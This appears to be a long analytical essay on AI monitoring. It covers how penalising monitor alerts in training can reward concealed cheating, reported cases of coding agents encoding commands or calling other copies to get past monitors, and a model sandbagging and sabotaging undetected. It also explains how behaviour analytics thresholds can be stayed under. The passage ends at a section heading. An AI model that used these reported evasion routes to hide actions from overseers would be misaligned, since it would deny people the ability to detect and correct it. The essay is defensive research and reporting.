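A monitor's recall is an average over the kinds of bad behaviour in a test set. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the bad runs and the monitor catches a fraction rᵢ of that kind, then

recall = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ

Suppose that 95% of a model's bad runs are open cheating, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, and 5% are concealed cheating, which it catches 5% of the time. The monitor's recall is about 86%. If the shares are reversed, its recall falls to about 9%. Training can change these shares, which stay fixed in a test set.

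A toy case shows how little it takes. Suppose a model can do a programming task in three ways. Open cheating earns a reward of 1. Concealed cheating earns 0.95, because working without a written plan causes an occasional mistake. Honest work earns 0.6, because some of the tasks are too hard. The developer subtracts a penalty λ for each alert, and the monitor catches the two kinds of cheating at the rates above. The average rewards are then

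- open cheating: 1 − 0.9λ
- concealed cheating: 0.95 − 0.05λ
- honest work: 0.6

| Penalty λ | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Honest work | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Open cheating |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Concealed cheating |
| 5 | −3.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Concealed cheating |
| 10 | −8.00 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Honest work |

Concealed cheating earns more reward than open cheating when 0.85λ exceeds 0.05, which happens when the penalty λ is above about 0.06. Honest work earns more than concealed cheating when 0.05λ exceeds 0.35, which happens when λ is above 7. At any penalty between those values, concealed cheating earns the most reward.

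With a penalty of 1, a model that used to cheat openly on every task would end up cheating covertly on every task. Alerts would fall from 90% of runs to 5%, so anyone who only counted alerts would think the model had greatly improved. Retesting the monitor on stored transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the monitor would still catch 90% of the old, open cheating.

A very large penalty seems to be the answer, but the calculation assumes that honest work never sets off the monitor. If the false positive rate is f, honest work earns 0.6 − fλ, and it beats concealed cheating only when

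λ · (0.05 − f) > 0.35

At a false positive rate of 2%, the penalty for an alert has to exceed about 12. At 5% or more, no penalty is large enough, because alerts then reduce the reward for honest work at least as much as the reward for concealed cheating. All three monitors in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* had false positive rates well above 5%.

Training can only reinforce what the model tries. If the model never tried concealed cheating, any penalty above 0.44 would make honest work the best remaining option, and the monitor would appear to have solved the problem. A short experiment might end at that point. In a longer one, even if only one attempt in 10,000 involved concealed cheating, a million attempts would include about 100 such cases, nearly all of which would earn a high reward.

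The outcome also depends on the 0.95 reward for concealed cheating. If the model needed to write out its plan to cheat well, concealed cheating might earn only 0.5. Honest work would then earn more than concealed cheating at every penalty, and a moderate penalty would work as intended. Putting a monitor in the reward therefore does not inevitably produce concealment, and it is most dangerous with models that can do a lot without writing their reasoning down.

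### Reward, selection and planning

In the toy case, the pressure comes from the reward, but a developer can also optimise a model against a monitor without using the monitor in training. Suppose a company has 100 candidate versions of a model, of which 80 cheat openly, 18 are honest and 2 conceal their cheating. The company keeps the versions that raise no alerts on ten tasks where cheating helps. Almost none of the open cheaters pass. All 18 honest versions pass if there are no false alarms, and about one of the two concealers passes on average.

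The share of versions that cheat has fallen from 82% to about 6%, which is a good result for the company, but the monitor will almost always miss the cheating that remains. Selection is a weaker pressure than reward because it can only preserve concealment that already exists. The pressure grows if the company builds new versions from the versions it kept and repeats the process.

A model's own planning can have a similar effect within a single task. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) warns that models more aware of their situation could learn to get around oversight. "Metagaming" is reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than only about the task.

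OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model first released that September, describes a test of how agents respond to a monitor's refusal. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a second model called Auto-review can block a risky command and tell the agent not to attempt anything similar. Each run began just after such a refusal. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs. It mostly retried similar commands, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in Auto-review's setup. Astra made no such attempts. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training, so Astra could not have trained on it.

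A model can learn concealment from the reward without ever representing the fact that a monitor exists, because training favours runs that raised no alert. Planning to conceal something requires some idea of the monitor, which may show up in the chain of thought. A developer who searches the reasoning for mentions of oversight will therefore find some of the planning, but possibly none of the concealment learned from the reward.

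### How this differs from jailbreaking

Developers of misuse classifiers are used to opponents who adapt. A jailbreaker whose request is refused can reword it and try again. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeded, and a skilled attacker would do better by learning from the refusals. OpenAI's jailbreak tests account for this by passing a model only if it withstands every attempt within a set budget.

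But the operator can ban a jailbreaker. If it closes an account after three flagged attempts, the chance of success per account falls to about 3%, and the attacker has to get another account to continue. Each flagged attempt also gives the operator a new example for training the classifier.

A model in training can make far more attempts than any person, and it receives a score for each one. Training has no equivalent of banning a user, because a penalty makes the flagged behaviour less likely but the model can still try something else on the next attempt. A developer can scrap the model, but this is expensive, and another model trained with the same rewards may well learn the same thing.

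After deployment, the model compares less favourably with a human attacker. Its weights normally stay fixed between tasks, so an agent that finds a gap in the monitor usually won't remember it in later tasks unless it saved notes or the developer trained on the run. The developer can also put the model in the same situation a thousand times and read its reasoning, which nobody can do with a human attacker. A monitor may therefore work reasonably well on a deployed model that has had little training pressure to evade it, even if it would fail as part of the training reward.

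### The monitor on OpenAI's coding agents

*How we monitor internal coding agents* (March 2026) describes OpenAI's own monitor, which covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. The monitor read everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. It reviewed sessions after they ended, so it could not stop an action in progress.

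The monitor caught agents encoding commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and trying to plant instructions for their users. One agent that had received the same automated question hundreds of times began to write commands aimed at whoever was asking. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming, or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test or task).

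*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories, or about seven a day, which a small team can read. Most monitors in the earlier experiments would produce far more alerts at their false positive rates. But the alert count doesn't measure how many cases the monitor missed.

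OpenAI's main evidence about how many cases the monitor missed was that it had also flagged every case employees reported themselves. A commenter on OpenAI's account objected that this was a weak test and asked how the company tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The OpenAI researcher who wrote the account replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that its reasoning would probably reveal the planning because models seemed unable to control their chains of thought. The researcher added that testing the monitor with attacks was now a high priority.

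Another reader asked why a model that had begun to scheme would report itself. The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern, but thought the most powerful models were still the best monitors for now. The misbehaviour OpenAI saw came mostly from an obsession with completing the task, which would not make the monitor protect the agent. OpenAI also ran several monitors on each trajectory, including older models.

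These answers were reasonable for the models of March 2026. If a model can't control its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a large advantage, even when the model has a motive to hide something. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published the same month, supported the assumption that models lack this control. Researchers told models to shape their reasoning in particular ways and measured how often they did. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time, and more reinforcement learning tended to reduce this ability, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

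A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits that examined OpenAI's system that summer, found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI has since expanded the system and put probes in front of the language models. When OpenAI replayed the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

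### Grading the reasoning by accident

OpenAI's policy against grading chains of thought turned out to be hard to follow. In May 2026 the company disclosed that a new automated check had found that graders had access to the models' chains of thought in some past training runs. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

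To look for damage, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could read the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference. It also measured monitorability, using a score from the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that monitorability had not clearly fallen, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

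Redwood Research saw a draft and published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and thought its evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too narrow for OpenAI's measurements to detect.

For example, suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered its score only in those. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, so the penalty would apply to about 15 trajectories in a million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and its monitorability score would not change because the rest of its reasoning would stay the same. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed something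 like this.

The size of modern training runs is what makes so small a share worrying. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not exclude a disagreement of about 1%, because graders with slightly different prompts disagree at least that often anyway. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the number of tokens under pressure could have been as high as

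1% × 1.5% × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion

OpenAI had run experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, and all but one used more affected samples than the training of any released model. The properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, changed little. The reviewer found this persuasive for those properties but noted that others may change at a different speed. For example, a rare admission of a bad motive could disappear long before the general style of the reasoning changed.

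In the reviewer's example, the chain of thought might still reveal a plan to do damage, but the company would lose evidence that the model has bad motives. It needs that evidence before it decides whether to use the model or train a successor on its outputs. A monitor could keep a high recall on harmful actions while its operator knew less and less about the model.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. An error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, compared with OpenAI's 1.5%. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Opus 4.6 was also affected by an earlier, smaller error. Two leading companies wanted to keep graders away from the reasoning but failed to do so across several generations of models. An automated check like OpenAI's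 seems a better safeguard than a policy alone.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful to monitors than those of earlier models. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and much better at controlling what it wrote. Forkast, a news site, reports controllability scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. By then, the assumption behind OpenAI's reply in March no longer held.

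OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor. One read only the model's reasoning, one read only its actions and their results, and one read everything, like the monitor OpenAI uses in practice. The result for the third kind matters most for security, and it was also worse than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

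Some tests pushed Astra to evade the monitors. It could then underperform on evaluations without being detected, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. Just learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests the risk is mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

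Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could, which makes that limit less reassuring. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. In the toy case, this ability raises the reward for concealed cheating from 0.5 towards 0.95. Monitoring only a model's actions would still catch many highly destructive ones, according to OpenAI, but it can't easily distinguish sandbagging from a lack of ability.

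OpenAI doesn't know why Astra became better at controlling its reasoning. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. The company is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase. The increase coincided with growth in what Astra can do without reasoning. If OpenAI is right about the grading, keeping graders away from the chain of thought was not enough to preserve it.

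Astra's architecture still worried outside experts. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, adding computation that does not appear in the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard on monitorability.

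OpenAI released Astra on the argument that it is better aligned than its predecessor, so less depends on the monitors. Part of the evidence comes from a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra's serious actions was less than 47% of its rate for Sol's, then Astra committed more of them than Sol did.

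Tests that score actions directly are better evidence, and they also favour Astra. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier but forbidden target next to the permitted one. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated office work with no written policy on when to ask for confirmation, harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. So the fall in alerts probably reflects better behaviour, at least in part.

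Astra often appears to recognise these tests, which weakens them as evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in about half of its samples at the highest effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute got less favourable results in simulated hacking exercises where the rules did not mention the internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered what was in scope, so a monitor would still have had relevant reasoning to read.

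Astra is therefore less monitorable and probably better behaved, and an operator can't easily tell how much of a fall in alerts comes from each change. OpenAI says that if monitorability keeps falling at this rate, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many forms of misalignment. Meanwhile, it has extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but monitoring more activity doesn't restore the monitor's lost recall.

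### What developers can do about the pressure

The most direct defence is to keep the monitor out of training. A developer can still use its findings. If the monitor shows that a model is tampering with a test, the developer can repair the test so that tampering earns no reward. In the toy case, the reward for both kinds of cheating then falls to zero, and honest work gets the highest reward without any penalty. Repairing the test is better than penalising alerts because it doesn't depend on the monitor detecting each attempt, although it only works for cheats that somebody has already found.

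Some pressure on the chain of thought remains even with perfect separation, and Redwood's review describes two sources. First, training a model to produce acceptable answers can also change how it reasons, because the same model writes both the answers and the reasoning. Second, companies train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, so a new model can inherit reasoning that an earlier accident made less informative. The reviewer thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading.

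OpenAI's training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. A developer probably couldn't avoid this and still produce a usable agent. But such penalties favour bad actions that the graders don't recognise, and a monitor that judges actions in much the same way will probably miss them too.

This is a reason to hold some monitors back, so that they affect neither the reward nor the choice between model versions. OpenAI does something similar when it tests defences against jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacking model that it did not use to generate training data, which helps it check whether the defence works on unfamiliar attacks. A developer could compare alerts from the monitors in regular use with alerts from those held back. If alerts from a regular monitor fell by 95% while alerts from a held-back one fell by only 20%, the model would probably be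 hiding its behaviour from the regular monitor.

The monitor held back has to make different mistakes from the one used in training. Feng and colleagues' five guards mostly failed on the same conversations, so a second copy trained on the same data would add little. The held-back monitor also loses some of its value each time the company rejects a version of the model because of its alerts, since this favours versions that evade this monitor too. A company could reserve it for a few major decisions, or leave it to outsiders. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo assess whether its training rewarded subversion and whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

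Developers can also try to get more information from the reasoning that remains. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's new reasoning improved detection. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model run at low reasoning effort and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing. A company might accept the extra computing for agents with access to sensitive systems.

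Finally, the developer can limit what the model learns from each alert. Auto-review notifies an agent when it blocks a command, which helps an honest agent find a safer way to finish its task but also shows a less careful one what will be blocked. The monitor still has to block actions that can't be undone, but for other actions it could alert a person without notifying the agent. The operator could also approximate a ban by ending the run after a second refusal.

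Secrecy about the monitoring as a whole is harder to defend. A reader of OpenAI's March account asked whether publishing the monitor's coverage would help future models evade it. The OpenAI researcher replied that other companies seemed to monitor less, and that making monitoring normal across the industry mattered more.

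## Behaviour analytics for accounts, applied to AI agents

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning becomes less useful as the model writes down less of it. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) works from records of what an account did, such as signing in, opening files and sending data, so it doesn't need the reasoning. Security companies designed UEBA for employees and now sell versions of it for AI agents, but several of its assumptions don't hold for agents.

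### From logs to a case

The software starts by collecting logs from technical systems and other sources. IBM includes human resources systems, because an employee who has given notice or has a grievance may be a greater risk.

Next, the software links each event to an identity. A log entry may contain only the name of a laptop, so the software looks up the owner and counts the event towards both the laptop and its owner.

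It then builds a baseline for each identity. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) uses a simple one, an average that gives more weight to recent activity, for measures such as login rates and downloads. The paper's system also compares how much data a user exports with how much colleagues in similar roles export, and scores only users who stand out. An accountant who exports thousands of records at the end of a quarter does not stand out if the other accountants do the same.

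The software scores new activity by its distance from the baseline. For a count x, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the usual score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

Other scores measure novelty, for example whether the account has ever used this tool or opened this folder before.

Most departures are harmless, so the software combines them before it alerts anyone. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gives each identity a risk r between 0 and 1 and updates it whenever a signal of weight w arrives:

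r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Three signals of weight 0.4 raise an identity's risk score from 0 to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78. An identity triggers an alert at 0.7, provided that at least two signals contributed or a single one was strong. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* describes the security company's product, which groups detections into a case when they occur within a set period and together exceed a risk threshold. An analyst then gets one timeline instead of many separate alerts.

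IBM says that combining minor alerts over time can reveal a slow but serious threat. But harmless oddities accumulate too, and can cause false alarms. In Canale's system, accumulated risk halves every six hours. Lengthening that period from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day.

### An agent that reads 40 files an hour

Suppose an agent that summarises documents reads an average of 40 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and the software raises an alert at three standard deviations above the average, which is 70 files. If the agent reads 400 files in an hour, it is (400 − 40) / 10 = 36 standard deviations above its average, and the software flags it. If it reads its usual 40 files plus a salary review that nobody authorised it to open, it is only (41 − 40) / 10 = 0.1 standard deviations above its average, and the software raises no alert.

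The single read may be far worse than the 400 reads, which could be harmless if a user had asked the agent to summarise a whole archive. A novelty score might flag the salary review if the agent had never opened that folder before, but it would also flag every legitimate first visit to a folder.

Agents that do nothing wrong also set off alerts. If hourly counts follow a bell curve, about 0.135% of hours will be more than three standard deviations above the mean. That is roughly one false alert a month for an agent that works around the clock, or about 32 a day for a company with 1,000 such agents. These alerts come from a single measure, but the software has many, and Canale's baselines cover 16 kinds of activity.

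A moving baseline can also absorb bad behaviour. Suppose the agent starts opening 20 files an hour that it doesn't need, raising its total from 40 to 60. That scores 2, which is below the threshold. If each new hour makes up 10% of the average, the average rises to about 53 after ten hours, and another hour with 60 files scores only 0.7.

### What Exabeam and Securonix sell

Exabeam already offered some detection of agent behaviour before it announced a larger release on 6 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam targets AI agent risk with connected, AI-driven security workflows* (2026) quotes the company's claim to be the first to apply UEBA to AI agents.

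Exabeam uses different signals for different kinds of agent. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, it looks mainly at the user's behaviour, including sudden increases in requests or tokens, repeated violations of the chatbot's safety rules, and the first use of a tool. For agents such as Claude Code, which work inside company systems, it looks for unusual sequences of tool calls and odd uses of credentials. Some agents have their own account in the company directory, like an employee, and Exabeam monitors these with the hundreds of rules it already has for people.

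Willbanks (2026), in *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise*, gives the example of a developer who uses an AI assistant to summarise source code. Later, the assistant opens new repositories, calls new APIs and sends external messages. Willbanks, who works in marketing at Exabeam, argues that each step looks acceptable but the sequence does not. The sequence would be worth checking, though the developer might have given the assistant a broader task.

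Securonix, a competitor, spent about a year extending its own UEBA product to agents. In *AEBA*, Hunt, the company's chief product officer, lists similar signals: an agent retrieves much more data than usual, opens unfamiliar repositories, uses tools it rarely needs, or works at odd hours. Hunt concedes that a deviation may come from misuse, a compromised agent, a configuration change or a legitimate new use.

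These are all vendors' claims about their own products, and none gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Exabeam's examples suggest that it is still mostly concerned with human attackers. It describes three attacks in detail: someone steals a user's ChatGPT session, someone steals a code-review agent's credentials, and a malicious employee reconfigures an agent to send out customer data. The model doesn't misbehave on its own in any of them. Hunt expects the first serious incidents to come from agents that do exactly what someone asked but with too much access or too little context. Such an agent might never depart from its baseline.

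### One agent, several accounts

An employee usually has one main account, but an agent may have several or share one with others. Exabeam describes an agent that calls a code repository with an API key, logs in to a database through a service account, and sends email from a separate address. In the logs, these look like three unrelated identities. If each produces one signal of weight 0.4, each has a risk of 0.4, which is too low to trigger an alert. If all three signals were attributed to one identity, its risk would be 0.78, which would trigger one.

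Sharing an account causes the opposite problem. Suppose 20 of the document agents use the same service account and together read an average of 800 files an hour. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √20 × 10, or about 45, and the alert threshold is about 134 files above the average. If the other agents behave as usual, one agent could read 174 files in an hour without setting off an alert, compared with 70 if it had its own account. If an agent uses an employee's account, an analyst may not be able to tell which of the two opened a file.

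Canale measured how much these links between identities matter in a simulated company. When he removed the inventory of devices, each person's account and laptop became separate identities, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose by 64%. In another test, he kept the same signals but stopped risk from spreading between linked identities. With ten false alarms allowed a day, recall fell from 81% to 62% for attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems.

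The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own account, which Exabeam recommends where possible. For agents that need several credentials, Exabeam is developing software that labels each action with the agent's identity. The software was not yet available in July 2026, and Exabeam said that linking the credentials themselves needed further research.

### Baselines that don't settle

Exabeam's baselines usually take about 14 days to form, and some rules need 28. An agent created for a single task may exist for only a few hours, so rules that depend on a baseline never apply to it. Exabeam acknowledges this gap and says it affects any product that relies on past behaviour.

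Even a long-lived agent may do work that varies too much for a useful baseline. Exabeam points out that two runs of the same workflow can produce completely different actions. It presents this as a reason to prefer behaviour analytics to fixed rules, but the variation is a problem for baselines too. Suppose half of an agent's jobs require 20 files and half require 200. The mean is 110 and the standard deviation is 90, so an alert threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be 380 files. On a small job, the agent could read 19 times as many files as it needed before triggering an alert.

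Separate baselines for different kinds of work would help. In Canale's simulation, most detectors missed large data thefts that were visible in only one log. He then added baselines for each account, each database table and each hour of the day, and similar ones for copying between data centres. These found 29 of the 39 thefts without adding any false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups. Canale designed the new baselines after seeing that the detectors had missed these thefts, so they would probably do less well on new cases. The equivalent for an agent would be a baseline for each type of task, which requires logs that record what the task was.

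A new model can also invalidate the baseline. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 runs by agents built on six models from five companies. Half the runs contained a planted backdoor, which makes an agent leak data when a particular trigger appears. Sanna trained classifiers to detect these runs from 51 measurements, including how long the steps took, the order of the tools and the amount of data going in and out. A classifier trained on runs from one model correctly classified 92.7% of new runs from the same model but only 49.2% of runs from the other five, which is no better than chance.

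Training one classifier on runs from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%, and adding the identity of the model behind each run as an input raised it to 90.6%. So nearly all of the improvement came from having examples of every model. The measurements that differed most between models were largely about timing, and Sanna notes that some of the differences may come from the companies' servers.

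Sanna compared different models, not successive versions of one, so a routine update may degrade the detector less. Still, Sanna recommends retraining the detector every quarter and immediately after a major update. If a company changed models every 60 days and needed 14 days for each new baseline, it would lack a mature baseline almost a quarter of the time, when it also knew least about how the new model behaves.

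### Faults that every copy shares

A model that misbehaves from its first day has no clean record to compare its later behaviour against. For employees, comparison with peers partly solves this problem, because someone with a bad habit stands out from colleagues who don't have it.

Peer comparison works less well for copies of the same model than for people, because the copies share whatever faults the model learned in training. People in a department can also share a bad habit, but they rarely all pick it up at the same time. Suppose a company runs 50 copies of an agent, and all of them open customer records they don't need. Each copy's anomaly score is then close to zero because it behaves like the others. If an engineer corrected one copy's instructions, that copy would be the outlier.

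A company could instead compare the agent with people who do the same job, or with agents built on another model. This might reveal a fault that all copies of the agent share, but Sanna's results suggest that models work so differently that many alerts would be about harmless habits. Comparing copies is still useful when something goes wrong with only one of them, for example because it has read a web page with planted instructions.

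### Evidence from insider-threat research

Insider-threat detection assumes that an authorised user who acts against the organisation leaves a detectable trace. *HBEE* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously tested this assumption against insiders driven by language models. Human insiders are already hard to detect. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that each user's normal behaviour keeps changing, that analysts who know the organisation have to keep adjusting the models, and that the systems still produce far more false positives than anyone can review.

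In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine learning to find network intrusions, despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding new attacks. They also noted that an operator needs to know whether unusual activity is harmful, which an anomaly score doesn't show.

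Canale's study provides recent numbers. He simulated a company with 200 employees, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems, which produced about 415,000 log events a day. He added 26 types of attack, including insiders who abuse emergency access and thieves who copy a model's weights. The table shows how many attacks several methods found at their normal settings, and how many they found when analysts would accept only ten false alarms a day:

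| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour baselines alone | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Baselines and rules combined | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Baselines and tuned rules combined | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk spreading between linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Baselines alone are almost useless when so few false alarms are allowed. They become valuable when the software combines them with rules and gives less weight to signals that occur often. Canale calculates the weight as w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.53 if its rule fires five times a day and 0.02 if it fires 390 times.

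This discount could be a problem with agents, which often do things for the first time. Canale found something similar with new software. When the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, detection of new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%, because the "never seen before" signal now appeared every day. More activity also gives analysts more to sort through. With ten times the people and traffic, one of the combined systems found 32% of attacks within ten false alarms a day, down from 62%.

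The simulation favoured the detectors, since every system kept complete logs. Even so, the combined system in the last row of the table detected only 30% of the ten attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, compared with 97% of the earlier types. A misaligned model is also likely to fail in some ways that nobody has written rules for. None of the suspects was an AI agent. The nearest equivalents were services and other accounts that don't belong to a person, and the best method for these accounts found only 58% of the attacks, even with no limit on false alarms.

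Canale also tested his methods on other people's data. The CERT dataset contains synthetic records of employees, some of whom are malicious insiders. Baselines alone detected 89% of the attacks in it but raised 291 false alarms a day. The combined methods detected 46–47% and raised 1.5 to 5.4 false alarms a day.

The results were much worse on real data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which recorded more than a billion logins and similar events over 58 days while a red team was breaking in. The baselines produced 32,000 novelty signals a day, because legitimate users were constantly logging in to machines they had never used before. Canale's systems found red-team activity only once within the limit on false alarms. These logs came from a single source and lacked the tables that link identities, so a company with more complete records might get better results.

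### Tests on agents' logs

Few researchers have tested this approach on AI agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, nine of which mainly aimed to detect anomalies in an agent's run. Six of those nine use a language model to judge the run in context, which is closer to a guard model than to UEBA. Sanna's study is one of the few that learn from measurements of earlier runs.

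In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to UEBA. They recorded an agent's tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and used normal runs to learn which calls follow which and under what conditions. One of their agents directs patients to hospital departments. It would break the learned order by recommending a department before looking up the symptoms, or follow that order but violate a condition by sending someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

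The researchers produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for this agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. With the two strongest language models doing the checking, *TraceAegis* caught 93–97% of the abnormal runs. Judging by the published scores, it also flagged about 3–8% of the normal ones. Without the learned profile, the same two models caught 49–78% of the abnormal runs and flagged about 2–5% of the normal ones. The profile helps, but even a 3% false-alarm rate would produce 30,000 false alarms in a million normal runs.

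In another test at a technology company, *TraceAegis* caught 132 of 140 altered sequences in an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities. In one of them, a file with hidden instructions made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. This agent always works through the same five stages, so a change in their order is easy to spot, but an agent that plans its own work has no such fixed order. *TraceAegis* also keeps every relationship between tools that it learns, so if a bad run gets into the data that defines "normal", later good runs won't remove its effect.

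Sanna's 92.7% also needs some caution because the classifiers learned from labelled examples of backdoored runs, which a UEBA product doesn't have. Sanna checked that every backdoored run differed noticeably from normal on at least two measurements, so the test included none that looked normal. Even with these advantages, the results imply many false alarms. For a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, 100 of them bad, Sanna estimates that the best version would catch 93 and wrongly flag about 700. Only about 12% of the alerts would be real, and that share would be lower if fewer than one session in 100 were bad.

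Both studies used planted anomalies, and neither tested a model that misbehaved on its own. An adversary who knows what a detector measures can also evade it by staying within the baseline, a limitation that Sanna acknowledges.

### Why the logs are still worth having

The best reason to use behaviour analytics on agents is that the model doesn't write the logs. An agent can leave a plan out of its reasoning or misreport what it did, but the file server still records which files it opened. If the company has set up its permissions properly, the agent would have to break into another system to change that record. Liu and colleagues needed no access to their agents' prompts or reasoning. Exabeam's planned software for labelling agents' actions would also record prompts and reasoning steps, which would give analysts more context, but the reasoning would be only as reliable as the model that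 wrote it.

Counting files or connections also doesn't require understanding the model's words. The count stays the same if the agent encodes its commands, works in Swahili or writes no reasoning, whereas anomaly scores on text and activations can change with the language alone. A statistical score also avoids two risks of using a language model as the monitor, which could accept a plausible excuse or collude with the agent if both are copies of the same model.

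Behaviour analytics probably makes different mistakes from a monitor that reads text, so it is a good candidate for the monitor that a developer keeps out of training.

Behaviour analytics is most useful for detecting sudden, large changes, such as a mass deletion, a bulk download or a connection to a new address. The activity behind the firewall alerts during the training of Alibaba's ROME agent was similar. For the single salary review, ordinary file permissions are a better defence. If the agent's account has no access to the folder, the server refuses the request and records the refusal, and an analyst can investigate without waiting 14 days for a baseline.

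## Firewall alerts during the training of Alibaba's ROME agent

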